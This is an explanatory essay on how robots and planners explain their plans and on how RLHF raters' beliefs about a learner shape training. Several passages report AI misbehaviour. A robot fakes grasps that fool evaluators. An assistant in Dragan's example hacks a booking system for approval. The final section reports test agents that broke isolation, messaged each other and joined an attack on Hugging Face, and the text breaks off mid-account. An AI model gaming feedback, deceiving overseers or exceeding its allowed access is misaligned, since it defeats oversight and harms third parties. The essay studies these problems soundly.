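In the Fetch example, the robot and its user have the same goal, and the only question is how to reach it. Explanation can do harm when their goals differ. Suppose the owner of the washing robot has two false beliefs, that the back door is unlocked and that the dryer is gentle on wool. The robot plans to use the dryer, and the stated goal is still only to get the washing dry.

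The minimal explanation is that the door is locked. After that correction, the dryer plan is the only one that works in the owner's mental model, so it is optimal. Mentioning what the dryer does to wool wouldn't change this, because the jumper isn't part of the goal, so the explanation is also monotonic. It fully meets both standards, yet it leaves out the one fact that would have made the owner stop the robot.

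An owner who already knew about the dryer could change the instruction after hearing about the door. So explanation can expose a badly chosen goal, provided the rest of the person's mental model is accurate and the robot explains itself before it acts.

The framework of Chakraborti and colleagues also allows a better answer, because the robot can correct the owner's beliefs about its goals. Suppose the owner believes the robot is trying to keep the jumper in shape, and the robot knows the owner believes this. The minimal explanation is still that the door is locked. But it is no longer monotonic, since an owner who later found out about the dryer would see that the plan fails the goal they have in mind. The shortest monotonic explanation now has two parts: the door is locked, and the robot's goal doesn't include keeping the jumper in shape. Most owners would not leave for work after hearing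 the second part.

This works only if the robot knows what its owner thinks the goal is. Besch and colleagues list mismatched goals among the problems they have yet to tackle. A robot that can't tell whether its owner cares about the jumper would have to ask, as the tea robot did, because explaining the locked door wouldn't tell it the answer.

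## The search-and-rescue robot and explanations people can follow

Model reconciliation, or explaining a plan by correcting a person's mental model, assumes that people accept every correction and then plan perfectly. In 2018, Chakraborti and colleagues tested this method on people aged 18 to 31 in a mock search-and-rescue task. As in their earlier example of a damaged building, the robot knows which paths have changed, while its commander has only the old map.

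### Explaining a route to a teammate

In one experiment, 22 people played the role of the robot. For each of 12 routes, they saw the true map with the route drawn on it, next to a teammate's outdated map. They had to mark changes on the teammate's map to show that the route was possible and that no better one existed. The researchers asked ten people to use as little information as they could and set no limit for the other twelve.

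The twelve people without a limit were free to choose, and they mostly marked every difference between the maps, possibly because there were few differences and nobody was in a hurry. The ten with a limit mostly produced minimal explanations. Chakraborti and colleagues take this as a sign that people prefer minimal explanations when communication is limited. But the instructions nearly spell out the definition of a minimal explanation, so the result mainly shows that people can find one on a small map.

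Participants were more confident that map corrections were necessary than that they were sufficient, and many wrote additional explanations in their own words. Some compared the route with specific alternatives the teammate might have in mind, or worked out how much effort those alternatives would take. Model reconciliation gives the listener the facts but leaves them to make that comparison themselves.

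### Judging the robot's route

In the other experiment, 27 people played the commander in a game with 12 maps. The robot proposed a route, and the player had to say whether it was the best one or merely one that worked. A right answer earned 50 points and a wrong one lost 20. Players could skip a map without losing points, or spend 5 points on an explanation in the form of changes to their map. High scorers could double their $10 payment.

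Players who asked for an explanation overwhelmingly gave the right answer. On some maps, the robot's explanation was incomplete: it showed that the route would work but not that it was the best. The right answer on those maps was "it works", and players generally gave it, so they weren't blindly trusting the robot. Most found the explanations helpful and easy to understand, and a majority strongly agreed that their trust in the robot had grown.

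The effect of the explanations is harder to judge, because the researchers counted right answers only among players who had asked for an explanation and didn't compare them with people who judged the same routes without one. After a complete explanation, the right answer was always "the best", so a player who gave that answer every time would have appeared to reason perfectly on those maps.

The game also tested explicable plans, which follow the route that is already best on the player's own map. Players asked for an explanation of these about a third of the time, considerably less often than for other plans. This supports the idea that a robot which does what people expect has less to explain. (The rates are approximate at best. Only 40 cases involved explicable plans, and the paper reports 447 cases in total, although 27 people with 12 maps each make 324.)

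In theory, nobody should have asked about an explicable plan, because the player's own map contained no better route. Chakraborti and colleagues suggest that players asked anyway because the scoring encouraged caution and because people don't plan optimally. Both explanations seem likely. If so, some players had every fact they needed and still couldn't tell that the route was the best one. Further corrections to the map would not have closed this inferential gap.

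So people seem to absorb corrections roughly as the theory assumes, and can usually check a route they are shown. They didn't have to predict a route in the game, because they always saw the whole route before answering.

### Putting the facts in a better order

Changing the order of the facts can help someone who struggles with the reasoning. *Progressive Explanation Generation for Human-robot Teaming* (Zhang and Zakershahrak, 2019) gives the example of two friends, Amy and Monica. Amy suggests a trip to an outlet mall. Monica says that her car is ready, then that the rain will stop soon, and only then that it's a holiday and the shops are closed. Each of the first two facts makes Amy keener on the trip before she learns that it can't work.

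A progressive explanation tries to keep each step easy by avoiding large changes to the listener's plan. In its simplest version, the robot chooses the corrections and their order to minimise

$$\sum_i \left\lvert C^*_i - C^*_{i-1} \right\rvert$$

where $C^*_i$ is the lowest cost of any plan in the person's mental model after the $i$-th correction. In the example, shopping costs Amy 5, or 1 if she has a car and good weather, and going to the park costs 10, or 9 with the same advantages. If the lower costs require both the car and the sun, the two orders compare like this:

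| Order of the facts | Cost of Amy's best plan, from start to finish | Total change |
|---|---|---|
| Car, sun, holiday | 5, 5, 1, 9 | 12 |
| Holiday, car, sun | 5, 10, 10, 9 | 6 |

Amy ends up in the park either way, but she changes her mind much less if she hears about the holiday first. Other versions of the measure square each change, so that one large change counts for more than several small ones, or use the number of plan steps that change instead of comparing costs.

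In tests without people, Zhang and Zakershahrak compared the squared version with the shortest explanations on two Rover problems. Progressive explanations reduced the average sum of squared changes from 97 to 83 on one problem, but only from 33.9 to 33.5 on the other. They also took about five times as long to find. The search may have missed some better orders, because it relies on an estimate of the remaining effort that should never be too high but sometimes is. For three equal steps of 1, the estimate is 4.5, while the squares add up to 3.

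*Order Matters* (Zakershahrak, Marpally and colleagues, 2020) learned from people how to order the facts in an explanation, because the difficulty people have with a change of plan may not be proportional to its cost. Participants directed someone out of a building after an earthquake, giving one fact at a time, and a program inferred which orders they favoured. It then matched 23 of 27 human explanations in new scenarios. Changes to the listener's plan mattered a good deal to the order people chose.

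The researchers then tested whether the learned order helps the listener. Participants had to give the correct plan for escaping from a damaged nuclear plant in which up to seven marked locations were dangerous. Before answering, they received warnings about these locations in the learned order, in random order, or in order of distance from the starting point. Afterwards they filled in the NASA Task Load Index (TLX), a standard questionnaire about mental demand, time pressure, effort and frustration.

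| Order of the warnings | Correct plans | Overall workload |
|---|---|---|
| Learned from people | 26 of 27 (96%) | 41.9 |
| Random | 41 of 48 (85%) | 52.5 |
| Distance from the start | 8 of 12 (67%) | 58.4 |

Zakershahrak and colleagues report that the difference in workload is statistically significant, but they give no test for the plans. Fisher's exact test, which suits small counts like these, gives a p-value of about 0.25 for the learned order against the random one, so that difference could easily be chance. The p-value is about 0.02 for the learned order against the distance order, but only 12 people received the distance order.

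The researchers also excluded 76 of the 163 responses because the person had failed a check question or taken more than four minutes. If a confusing order slows people down, excluding slow responses understates the harm it does. The workload result owes more to frustration and time pressure than to mental effort, since ratings of mental demand were almost the same for the learned order (56.2) and the distance order (57.4).

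Even so, this experiment comes closer to testing the inferential gap than the rescue game did, because participants had to turn a list of facts into a plan. However, they made their own plans and did not have to predict what a robot would do.

### Explaining during the plan

A robot can also explain its plan piece by piece while carrying it out. *Online Explanation Generation for Planning Tasks in Human-Robot Teaming* (Zakershahrak, Gong and colleagues, 2019) gives the example of Mark, whose voice assistant helps him get ready for work. He usually makes fresh coffee, eats a large breakfast and drives to the office, but today he has no coffee beans, an early meeting and a broken car. The assistant mentions the beans when it suggests instant coffee, the meeting when it suggests a light breakfast, and the car when it is time to call a taxi, rather than explaining everything when he wakes up.

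To explain its own plan this way, a robot goes through four steps:

1. It works out the plan that the person expects, using its estimate of their mental model.
2. It finds the first action at which that plan differs from its own.
3. Just before that action, it gives the smallest set of corrections that makes the two plans agree up to that point.
4. It adds the corrections to its estimate of the mental model and goes back to the first step.

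A later correction can make an earlier action look wrong, as it did for the Fetch user who read about the torso in the manual. In the strictest version of the method, the robot therefore chooses corrections that keep every past action sensible. Another version requires only the next action to make sense, on the assumption that busy people don't review earlier actions. A third allows for several optimal plans in the mental model, and the robot gives no correction as long as one of them begins the way its own plan does.

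Zakershahrak and colleagues recruited 150 people online to supervise a simulated Mars rover. The introduction left out several facts, such as the rover's limited storage and its need to calibrate the camera before taking a picture. Participants watched 30 actions and said whether each was questionable. Two of the 30 were random actions that the researchers had planted. To keep people busy, the task also included three spatial puzzles. The results for the 94 valid responses were:

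| When the corrections arrived | Average accuracy | Actions questioned, out of 30 |
|---|---|---|
| All at the start | 80% | 7.3 |
| At evenly spread times, split at random | 75% | 8.8 |
| Before the actions they explained (three versions) | 85–87% | 4.9–5.3 |

The three online versions did better than the other two methods on both measures (p < 0.001), and people rated them as less work on the TLX. The three versions did not differ significantly from one another. Splitting up the corrections at random was worse than giving them all at once, so the benefit must come from the timing and not just from splitting them up.

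The accuracy figures need some care, because a participant who never questioned anything would have been right about 28 of the 30 actions, or 93%, which is better than the average in any group. The researchers discarded responses that failed to identify the planted actions, which rules out such people but also selects participants by how well they did the task. The experiment shows fairly well that timely corrections reduce false alarms, but it is less clear whether they also help people notice real mistakes. Participants judged each action when they saw it and didn't have to predict the rover's next action.

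Spreading out an explanation has a drawback that the experiment couldn't show, because the rover's supervisors had no reason to change its goal. The washing robot's owner does have a reason to change its goal, but may already be at work if the robot doesn't mention the jumper until it is about to run the dryer. Mark might also have preferred to hear about his car before he sat down to breakfast.

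### Leaving out the details

Sometimes the reasoning is too long for people to follow, whatever the order or timing of the explanation, and the robot needs a simpler version of the problem. *Why Couldn't You do that?* (Sreedharan, Srivastava and colleagues, 2019) considers how a robot can explain that a task is impossible. This is awkward to explain because there is no plan to point to. A complete proof may have to rule out millions of plans, and existing methods produce such proofs for computers to check.

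In their example, a woman asks a taxi service to send one taxi for herself and three friends. The service replies that this is impossible and offers two taxis. A new city rule, which she doesn't know about, limits each taxi to two passengers.

To simplify a model, the robot deletes some fluents from every precondition, effect and goal. Deleting a precondition can make a forbidden action possible, but it never blocks an action that was possible. Every plan that works in the full model therefore still works in the simplified one. So if the simplified problem has no solution, the full problem has none either, and the person only needs to understand the simplified one.

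The robot builds its explanation as follows:

1. It looks for the simplest model in which the task is still impossible. For the taxi, this might leave out the streets, the fuel and the traffic, but it has to include the limit on passengers.
2. It simplifies once more, so that the task becomes possible, and lists the subgoals that every plan has to achieve there. Without the limit, any plan for four people has to pass through a state with three passengers in the taxi.
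3. It puts the missing detail back and looks for the first subgoal on the list that it can no longer achieve. This is the state with three passengers.

The customer then hears that the taxi can't hold three passengers, and why. The subgoals are like the bottlenecks on the way to the museum, but here the robot uses them to show where every attempt fails. The same procedure works when a task is impossible only because the person insists on something, such as a particular route.

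The robot doesn't need to know exactly what the person believes. It assumes that the person's mental model is one of the possible simplifications of its own, and prepares an explanation that would work for the least informed person. In tests on five planning domains, these explanations were almost as short as when the robot knew the person's model. Some were still long, with an average of 13 corrections in a domain called Depots.

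*Using state abstractions to compute personalized contrastive explanations for AI agent behavior* (Sreedharan, Srivastava and Kambhampati, 2021) applies simplified models to questions about why a robot didn't do something else. Suppose the Fetch user asks why the robot doesn't just pick up the block and drive off. That plan works in a model with no fluents for the arm or the torso, so the robot can guess that the user has something like this model in mind. Adding "the arm is tucked" to the model makes the plan fail, so the robot can explain the problem without mentioning the torso.

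*Explain it as simple as possible, but no simpler* (Sreedharan, Srivastava and Kambhampati, 2025) presents a more general version that can simplify a problem in other ways. It describes a robot chef that can't bake a cake. The robot's full model includes the movements of its arm and the probability that something slips. The robot finds that baking would be impossible even if it ignored these details, because it has no whisk. It shows the user a simple model in which mixing requires a whisk, followed by an imagined attempt that fails at the mixing step. The imagined attempt is meant to help people who can't draw the conclusion from the simple model alone.

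Sreedharan and colleagues studied whether people like such explanations by showing online participants a dialogue in which Alice asks for a different delivery plan and Bob has to explain why it's impossible. In one test, 39 people chose between the impossible subgoal alone, the subgoal with an example of a failed plan, and three failed plans without the subgoal. About 95% chose an option with the subgoal, and about half chose the subgoal alone.

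The other test, with 60 people, replaced the three failed plans with a single one. About 75% chose an option with the subgoal. Two of the three options included it, so people choosing at random would have done so 67% of the time, and the difference could be due to chance. People seem to dislike reading about three failed plans, but the evidence that they prefer a subgoal to a single failed plan is weak. Neither test checked whether anyone understood the problem better.

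Separate evidence suggests that people simplify problems when they explain things themselves. In *How Humans Explain the Difference in the Quality of Plans* (2026), Krarup, Coles and colleagues gave 20 people four planning problems and asked why a restriction made each one slower or impossible. In one problem, a driver has to take meat to a butcher, and the meat spoils after 21 minutes without refrigeration. The direct road takes 20 minutes but crosses a bridge with a weight limit, and the other road takes 25 minutes. Participants had to explain why the driver can't use the large unrefrigerated truck.

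A good answer is the weight limit, because the large truck could make the delivery if the limit didn't exist. Krarup and colleagues measure this by deleting a detail from the problem and checking how much of the difference between the original plan and the restricted one disappears:

$$1 - \frac{\text{difference in cost without the detail}}{\text{difference in cost with the detail}}$$

A score of 1 means the detail explains the whole difference, and 0 means it explains none. The participants' explanations corresponded to simplifications of this sort. An older study, *Abstraction for Zooming-In to Unsolvability Reasons of Grid-Cell Problems* (2019), found the same for grid puzzles, but the way people mix several levels of detail in one explanation was hard to reproduce. Both studies concern how people explain, which may differ from what helps them understand.

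### Liking an explanation and predicting the robot

Someone can be pleased with an explanation and still predict badly, like the Fetch user who has heard about the torso but not the arm. A questionnaire won't detect this mistake. In *Towards Transparent Robotic Planning via Contrastive Explanations* (2020), 100 people looked at routes on a grid and rated how well they understood each explanation and how much they trusted it. Such ratings are useful to a designer who wants people to keep using a robot, but they are weak evidence of whether those people could choose a better goal for it.

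Direct tests of understanding often give less encouraging results. *(When) Are Contrastive Explanations of Reinforcement Learning Helpful?* (2022) compared complete descriptions of a trained agent's policy with descriptions of only how it differs from another policy. Participants answered between 72% and 92% of the questions correctly, and the type of explanation made no significant difference. The complete descriptions were generally less demanding, even though people are supposed to want explanations that draw a comparison with an alternative.

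For this reason, *Contrastive explanations of BDI agents* (2026) treats preference and effectiveness as separate questions. BDI agents are programs built around explicit beliefs, desires and intentions. The paper cites an experiment on self-driving cars by Omeiza and colleagues. Explanations that compared the car's action with an alternative did not significantly improve understanding over plain answers to "why", but they did make people significantly better at deciding who was accountable for a collision or near miss.

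That split result raises the question of what an explanation is for. *Explainable Reinforcement Learning Agents Using World Models* (2025) describes a randomised trial with 70 people that separates four possible benefits: finding the cause of an agent's mistake, satisfaction, trust, and mental effort. Finding the cause is an objective test, but it comes after the mistake, and a person about to give a robot a goal needs to know beforehand what it will do. The study of grandmasters and AlphaZero came closer to measuring this by counting how often a player chose the program's actual move.

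*HiBRIDGE* (2026) describes a test of this kind for a robot that takes part in group conversations. Participants watch clips that stop just before the robot speaks. In one task, they see an explanation of the robot's decision but not the decision, and infer whom it will address and what kind of remark it will make. In another, they predict the decision without an explanation, using whatever they have learned from earlier clips.

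The task without an explanation is the better test of prediction. When people can read the robot's reasons for a decision, they may be able to guess the decision from the wording, and outside an experiment they won't have those reasons before the robot acts. But people can also learn a robot's habits by watching it, so to credit the explanations with a correct prediction, researchers would have to compare these participants with others who saw the same clips without explanations.

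## The cliff road and raters who misjudge the learner

People can train a system by watching two clips of its behaviour and choosing the better one. This involves a prediction, though they may not realise it, because which clip they should choose depends on what the system will do after learning from their choice. A person who misjudges the system can give a sensible-looking answer that teaches it something dangerous.

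This method is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). OpenAI's *Learning from human preferences* (2017) describes an early version that taught a simulated robot to do a backflip. The robot started by moving at random. Every so often, a person watched two clips and picked the one that looked more like a backflip. A program found the reward function that best explained these choices, and the robot practised to earn more of that reward. As the robot improved, the program showed the person the pairs of clips whose ranking was most uncertain. The backflip took about 900 choices and less than an hour of the person's time, while the robot practised for about 70 simulated hours. Developers have since used RLHF to train language models.

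### A driver that doesn't exist yet

*A Descriptive and Normative Theory of Human Beliefs in RLHF* (Dandekar, Deshmukh and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a self-driving car with two routes to its destination. One runs straight there along the edge of a cliff, and the other is longer but stays well away from the edge. A rater sees a clip of each and prefers the cliff road because it's faster. The car learns to take that road, but it doesn't drive perfectly, so it may go over the edge while trying to copy the clip, or copy it successfully and go over later.

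The rater knew where the car should go and saw correctly what happened in both clips, but misjudged how well the car would drive after training. The owner of the washing robot had to predict what an existing robot would do, while this rater had to predict a policy that training hadn't produced yet and that depended partly on the rater's own choices.

### Three models of a rater's choice

To learn from comparisons, a program needs an assumption about how people make them. The usual assumption is that people give each clip a score and tend to choose the one with the higher score:

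$$P(\sigma^{+} \succ \sigma^{-}) = \frac{e^{\alpha \sum_{\sigma^{+}} \gamma^{t} u_t}}{e^{\alpha \sum_{\sigma^{+}} \gamma^{t} u_t} + e^{\alpha \sum_{\sigma^{-}} \gamma^{t} u_t}}$$

This is the probability that the rater prefers clip $\sigma^{+}$ to clip $\sigma^{-}$. The number $u_t$ is the score for step $t$, and a higher $\alpha$ means that the rater chooses the lower-scoring clip less often. Dandekar and colleagues propose a new score and compare it with two standard ones:

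| Model | Score for a step | What the score measures |
|---|---|---|
| Partial return | $r_t$ | The reward earned in that step |
| Regret | $A^{*}(s_t, a_t)$ | How good the action is if the car drives perfectly afterwards |
| Belief-based | $A^{\pi_{\text{belief}}}(s_t, a_t)$ | How good the action is if the car then drives as the rater expects |

The advantage $A^{\pi}(s,a) = Q^{\pi}(s,a) - V^{\pi}(s)$ is the extra reward the car can expect from taking action $a$ and then following policy $\pi$, instead of following $\pi$ from the start.

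Dandekar and colleagues illustrate the difference with a small decision problem. The car first chooses between a safe and a risky option. The safe option gives a reward of 0, and the risky one leads to a second choice, where the car either wins or loses. Suppose a win is worth 1 and a loss −1. If the trained car loses with probability $p$, the risky option is worth $(1-p) - p = 1 - 2p$, which is below 0 whenever the car loses more than half the time.

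Now suppose the car would lose 70% of the time, so the risky choice is worth −0.4. The rater compares two clips that show only the first choice, which earns no reward either way. With $\alpha = 5$ and no discounting, the three models predict:

| Model | Value of the risky clip | Value of the safe clip | Chance that the rater picks the risky clip |
|---|---|---|---|
| Partial return | 0 | 0 | 50% |
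| Regret | 1 | 0 | 99% |
| Belief-based, with a correct belief | −0.4 | 0 | 12% |

(The table leaves out $V$, which lowers or raises both values by the same amount.)

A rater who imagines a perfect driver will almost always choose the risky clip, and the car will average a reward of −0.4 instead of 0. Trusting the car too little can also lower its reward. If the car would lose only 20% of the time, choosing the safe clip would give up an average reward of 0.6.

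If the rater also compared a clip of a win with a clip of a loss, the car might learn to win, and then the risky choice would be the right one. But Dandekar and colleagues ask what a rater should believe when the set of clips is fixed. They answer that an ideal belief leads the rater to make the choices that teach the car the best policy it could learn from those clips. If raters could make unlimited comparisons without error, and the car could learn any policy, the ideal belief would be that the car will drive perfectly. With few clips, inconsistent raters or a car with bad steering, that belief might not be ideal.

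### A limit on the damage

Dandekar and colleagues prove a theorem about how much a wrong belief can cost. Let $\delta$ be the difference between the value a rater gives to one action in one state and the value an ideal belief would give it. If $\pi^{\delta}$ is the policy that results from this rater's choices and $\pi^{*}$ the one that results from ideal choices, then

$$J(\pi^{\delta}) \geq J(\pi^{*}) - \frac{\delta}{1-\gamma}$$

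where $J$ is a policy's expected discounted reward. The proof starts from the fact that a wrong value changes the policy only if it makes the wrong action look best. The two policies then differ in a single state, and each visit to that state costs at most $\delta$. Even if the car is in that state at every step, the discounted visits add up to no more than $1 + \gamma + \gamma^2 + \dots = 1/(1-\gamma)$.

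This limit can be very loose. With $\gamma = 0.9$, the risky choice in the example is worth −0.36, and someone who imagines a perfect driver values it at 0.9. The difference is 1.26, so the theorem allows a loss of up to 12.6, while the actual loss is 0.36. The car makes this choice only once, but the theorem also covers cases where it comes up at every step. A version in the paper's appendix accounts for how often the car visits the state, which lowers the limit to 1.26.

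The paper's measure of $\delta$ also has a problem. Anyone who thinks the car will lose more than half the time chooses the safe clip, so every such belief is ideal by the paper's definition, and $\delta$ is the distance to the closest one. A rater who thinks the car will lose 49.9% of the time is therefore almost ideal, with a $\delta$ of about 0.002, and the theorem would limit the loss to about 0.02. But this rater still chooses the risky clip, and the loss is the full 0.36. The argument works if $\delta$ measures the distance from the truth about the car, which is probably how most readers would interpret it.

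The theorem also assumes that each clip is one step long, that the rater always chooses consistently, and that the car learns about each state separately. A neural network doesn't learn that way, because training it on one state can change its behaviour in others. Dandekar and colleagues leave a theorem for that case to future work.

### Optimistic raters on a grid

They also tested the idea with simulated raters on a 7×7 grid. The goal was on the same edge as the start, with two cliff squares in between, so every shortest safe route ran right beside the cliffs. The learner moved at random some of the time, which stood in for bad steering and other limits. The simulated rater knew the best policy for a learner with a given amount of randomness, but could be wrong about the amount. The learner trained on the rater's comparisons of 100 random paths. Its average rewards were:

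| Randomness the rater assumed | Actual randomness 0 | Actual randomness 0.1 | Actual randomness 0.3 | Actual randomness 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 7.92 | 3.11 | −4.07 | −8.45 |
| 0.1 | 3.49 | 1.47 | −4.92 | −10.91 |
| 0.3 | 1.71 | −0.88 | −3.70 | −8.18 |
| 0.5 | 3.47 | −0.32 | −4.14 | −7.36 |

A correct belief gave the best result in three of the four columns. When the learner was very unsteady, a rater who assumed perfect control taught it to walk beside the cliffs, and it often fell off.

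But correct beliefs helped less than this suggests. Compared with assuming perfect control, a correct belief gained 0.37 points when the actual randomness was 0.3 and 1.09 when it was 0.5, but lost 1.64 when it was 0.1. Results also didn't get steadily worse as beliefs moved further from the truth. With the most unsteady learner, a rater who assumed a little randomness did worse than one who assumed none. The experiment shows that assuming a perfect learner can be a mistake, but not that more accurate raters produce better policies in general.

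### What a crash video does to preferences

To test whether people take a learner's abilities into account when they compare clips, Dandekar and colleagues asked 259 people to compare 15 pairs of videos of a simulated self-driving car. All the driving was legal, but in each pair the car saved time in one video and drove more cautiously in the other. In one pair, for example, the car either overtook a slow driver or stayed behind.

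Before the comparisons, one group watched a video of the car driving well and overtaking successfully. Another group watched it drift across lanes and crash into obstacles, and a control group saw no video. The researchers told everyone that their preferences would be used to improve the car.

After the researchers removed people who failed attention or other quality checks and balanced the groups, each group had 46 people. They averaged each person's answers, counting only those the person was extremely confident about. People who had seen the crash had a stronger preference for cautious driving than people who had seen the good driving (p = 0.015). The effect was small, with a Cliff's delta of 0.31. If you picked one person at random from each group, the one who had seen the crash would have the stronger preference for caution about two times in three, counting ties as half.

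Neither group differed significantly from the control group, so the study doesn't show whether the crash made people more cautious, the good driving made them less so, or both. A crash might also make people more cautious about driving in general, without changing their beliefs about this car. To check this, the researchers asked people straight after the video which skills the car still needed to learn. GPT-4, an OpenAI language model, rated how safe the answers made the car sound, and the ratings were lower in the group that had seen the crash. This is some evidence that the video changed beliefs about the car, but a general fear of crashes could still be part of the effect.

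Dandekar and colleagues didn't train a car on these answers, so the study can't show that better-informed raters would have produced a better driver. They recommend telling raters about known limitations, or showing them the current policy's behaviour between rounds of training. This resembles model reconciliation, except that raters learn about the robot before they judge it rather than after it has made a plan. The researchers add that the clips must be representative, since the same technique could hide the car's failures and steer raters towards whatever answers a developer wants.

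Showing raters the current policy has a drawback early in training, because the car will probably drive better by the end. Raters who have just watched it crash may teach it to avoid roads it will soon be able to handle. Showing them new videos as the car improves would help, but their early answers would stay in the data unless someone removed them.

### A hand in front of the camera

The cliff-road rater saw the clips correctly, but raters can also misunderstand what a clip shows. In one of OpenAI's 2017 experiments, a robot being trained to grasp objects learned instead to put its hand between the camera and the object. It only appeared to be grasping the object, but the human evaluators approved. The researchers solved this particular problem by adding thick white lines to the scene to make depth easier to judge.

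*Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight* (Lang and Forré, 2025) uses this illusion to introduce a more general approach. It proposes modelling what the evaluator believes happened and treating the feedback as a judgement of that. Earlier methods inferred people's beliefs from their actions, while this approach uses their beliefs to interpret their feedback.

In this model, a belief about a behaviour is a vector, a list of numbers that records how strongly each feature seems to be present. A second vector records how strongly each feature is actually present, and the evaluator's objective gives each feature a weight. The behaviour's true value is the sum of the actual strengths, each multiplied by its weight. The feedback reflects the same sum calculated with the believed strengths.

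Suppose there are two features, "the ball is in the hand" and "the hand is hovering in front of the ball". The evaluator cares only about the first, so the true weights are $(1, 0)$. They watch three clips from the front:

| Behaviour | Actual strengths | Believed strengths | Value shown by feedback | True value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hand grasps the ball | (1, 0) | (1, 0) | 1 | 1 |
| Hand hovers in front of the ball | (0, 1) | (1, 0) | 1 | 0 |
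| Hand stays away | (0, 0) | (0, 0) | 0 | 0 |

(Comparisons only reveal differences in value, so the example sets the value of staying away to 0.)

A program that assumes the evaluator saw everything correctly will infer that the weights are $(1, 1)$. It will treat hovering as just as good as grasping, and hovering may well be easier to learn. If the program has an accurate model of what the evaluator believes, it can infer that both approvals were for a ball in the hand, and it correctly gives grasping a weight of 1. But the evaluator never knew they were looking at hovering, so the program learns nothing about hovering's weight, which could be 0, 5 or −5.

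One more clip, filmed from the side, would settle this. The evaluator can see the gap between the hand and the ball, so the believed strengths are $(0, 1)$. They rate the clip no higher than one in which the hand stays away, so the program infers that the second weight is 0. The program will then correctly give hovering no value, even in front-view clips, where the evaluator still approves of it.

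### When feedback is enough

Lang and Forré give a general condition for this to work. Let $E$ be a matrix whose rows are the believed strengths for each clip, and $\Lambda$ a matrix whose rows are the actual strengths for each behaviour. With enough feedback, the program can identify the true value of every behaviour if, for every vector $v$,

$$E v = 0 \quad \Rightarrow \quad \Lambda v = 0$$

Here $v$ is a possible error in the weights. The left side means that the error would not change any feedback, so the program could never detect it. The right side means that the error would not change the value of any behaviour, so it would be harmless. Lang and Forré call a belief model complete if every undetectable error is harmless.

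With only the three front-view clips, the model isn't complete. For any number $c$, the error $v = (0, c)$ changes none of the feedback but changes the value of hovering by $c$. The feedback can therefore determine the value of grasping while leaving the value of hovering completely undetermined. In general, the remaining ambiguity is exactly the set of values $\Lambda v$ for undetectable errors $v$. After the side view adds the row $(0, 1)$ to $E$, the only undetectable error is zero.

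The condition can hold even if the evaluator is wrong about everything. If an evaluator always mistook grasping for hovering and hovering for grasping, a program that knew about the mix-up could recover their objective perfectly from their feedback. An evaluator who sees most clips correctly but never recognises one important feature is much less useful.

In another of Lang and Forré's examples, the evaluator doesn't notice a flaw in computer code. By the same reasoning, if the evaluator marks down that kind of flaw in short programs, where they can see it, a system could infer that they would also object to it in a long program that they approved. This wouldn't work for a flaw that the evaluator can't recognise anywhere.

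### Uncertainty about the wrong thing

Dragan (2024) gives a similar example in *Implications of Human Model Misspecification for Alignment*, a talk on her AI safety work at Google DeepMind. A user asks an AI assistant for a table at a fully booked restaurant. The assistant hacks the booking system and replaces someone else's name with the user's. The user sees the reservation and gives a thumbs up, which they wouldn't have done if they had known about the hacking.

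Dragan also mentions an experiment that used RLHF on tasks where the researchers knew the correct reward. Human evaluators rated the systems as improving, but the systems performed worse and their output became harder to judge. So training may both repeat an evaluator's mistakes and push a system towards situations where the evaluator makes them.

One response is to keep the system uncertain about the reward, as inverse reward design does. Dragan recommends this because it stops the system from jumping to conclusions. For example, if people like answers with a few emojis, the system shouldn't infer that they want hundreds. But she says uncertainty doesn't solve the problem of systematically biased feedback, which will still lead the system to infer the wrong thing.

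In the grasping example, a program might start out quite unsure whether hovering is valuable. If it assumes that the evaluator sees correctly, it will treat every approval of a fake grasp as evidence that hovering is valuable, and after a thousand approvals it will be wrongly confident. To avoid this, it would have to be uncertain about what the evaluator believed as well as what they wanted.

### When the belief model is wrong

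One objection is that nobody can model another person's beliefs exactly, and a wrong model will misread feedback that a simpler method would have read correctly. Suppose the program wrongly assumes that the evaluator is also fooled by the side view. The evaluator sees that the hand is only hovering and gives it no credit, but the program reads this as a rating of 0 for a ball in the hand. It has already learned from the front-view grasp that a ball in the hand is worth 1. If it gives the two ratings equal weight, the best compromise is 0.5, so it undervalues a real grasp.

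Lang and Forré raise this difficulty and reply that the model only has to *cover* the true belief model, not match it exactly. A model covers the true one if, for any objective the evaluator might have, it contains some set of weights that gives every behaviour its true value and also predicts the feedback correctly. It can use different features from the evaluator's, including ones the evaluator has never thought of.

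A covering model that is also complete is enough to recover the true values. At least one set of weights matches both the feedback and the true values because the model covers the true model, and any other weights that match the feedback give the same values because the model is complete. The program can therefore use any weights that match the feedback.

Adding features makes it more likely that the model can express what the evaluator wants, but each new feature needs feedback to determine its weight. If the program added "the hand is close to the camera" as a third feature, and the hand was close to the camera in exactly the clips where it hovered, the program couldn't determine which of the two the evaluator disliked. That would be harmless only if the two features also always occurred together in the robot's behaviour.

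Lang and Forré suggest building covering models from foundation models, large networks trained on broad data, which may already represent most of the features that people care about. Dragan offers some support for this hope. She used to worry that a robot told to clean a room would knock down a house of cards, but she points out that Gemini, Google's language model, has learned that the owner probably wants to keep it. She is less confident about extracting such knowledge in a usable form. In her talk, she asked a language model about a proposal to make people merely think they were happy. The model rejected the proposal when she asked for a yes or no with an explanation, but accepted it when she asked only for a yes or no.

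It is also hard to tell whether a model covers an evaluator's real beliefs. Feedback that no weights can explain would show that it doesn't, but a good fit is little evidence that it does. The program that assumed the evaluator saw everything correctly fit all three front-view ratings perfectly, with weights of $(1, 1)$, but still gave a fake grasp the same value as a real one.

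## AI agents whose operators did not foresee the plan

Most of the examples so far come from thought experiments or small problems with simulated people. In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI neither intended nor expected this.

OpenAI published a technical report on the incident on 26 August. The same day, *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) presented the results of six days' work at OpenAI's offices. Wijk and Cotra work for METR, which evaluates AI systems, and Greenblatt works for Redwood Research, which studies AI safety.

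### A test of hacking skill

The agents were taking a test called ExploitGym, which measures how well a model can attack software. Each agent received a program with a known flaw and had to use that flaw to retrieve a hidden piece of data, called a flag. It was told to use only that flaw and that it would fail if it got the flag any other way. OpenAI switched off some of its usual safeguards for the test to find the upper limit of the models' abilities.

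OpenAI meant each agent to work alone, cut off from the internet and from the other agents. Under those conditions, an agent could only retrieve the flag or fail. Instead, about 1,200 of the tens of thousands of agents found a way to communicate and sent each other more than 70,000 messages and files in less than a week. Agents also reached the internet, and about 700 took part in the attack on Hugging Face, which gave them access to private data and code.

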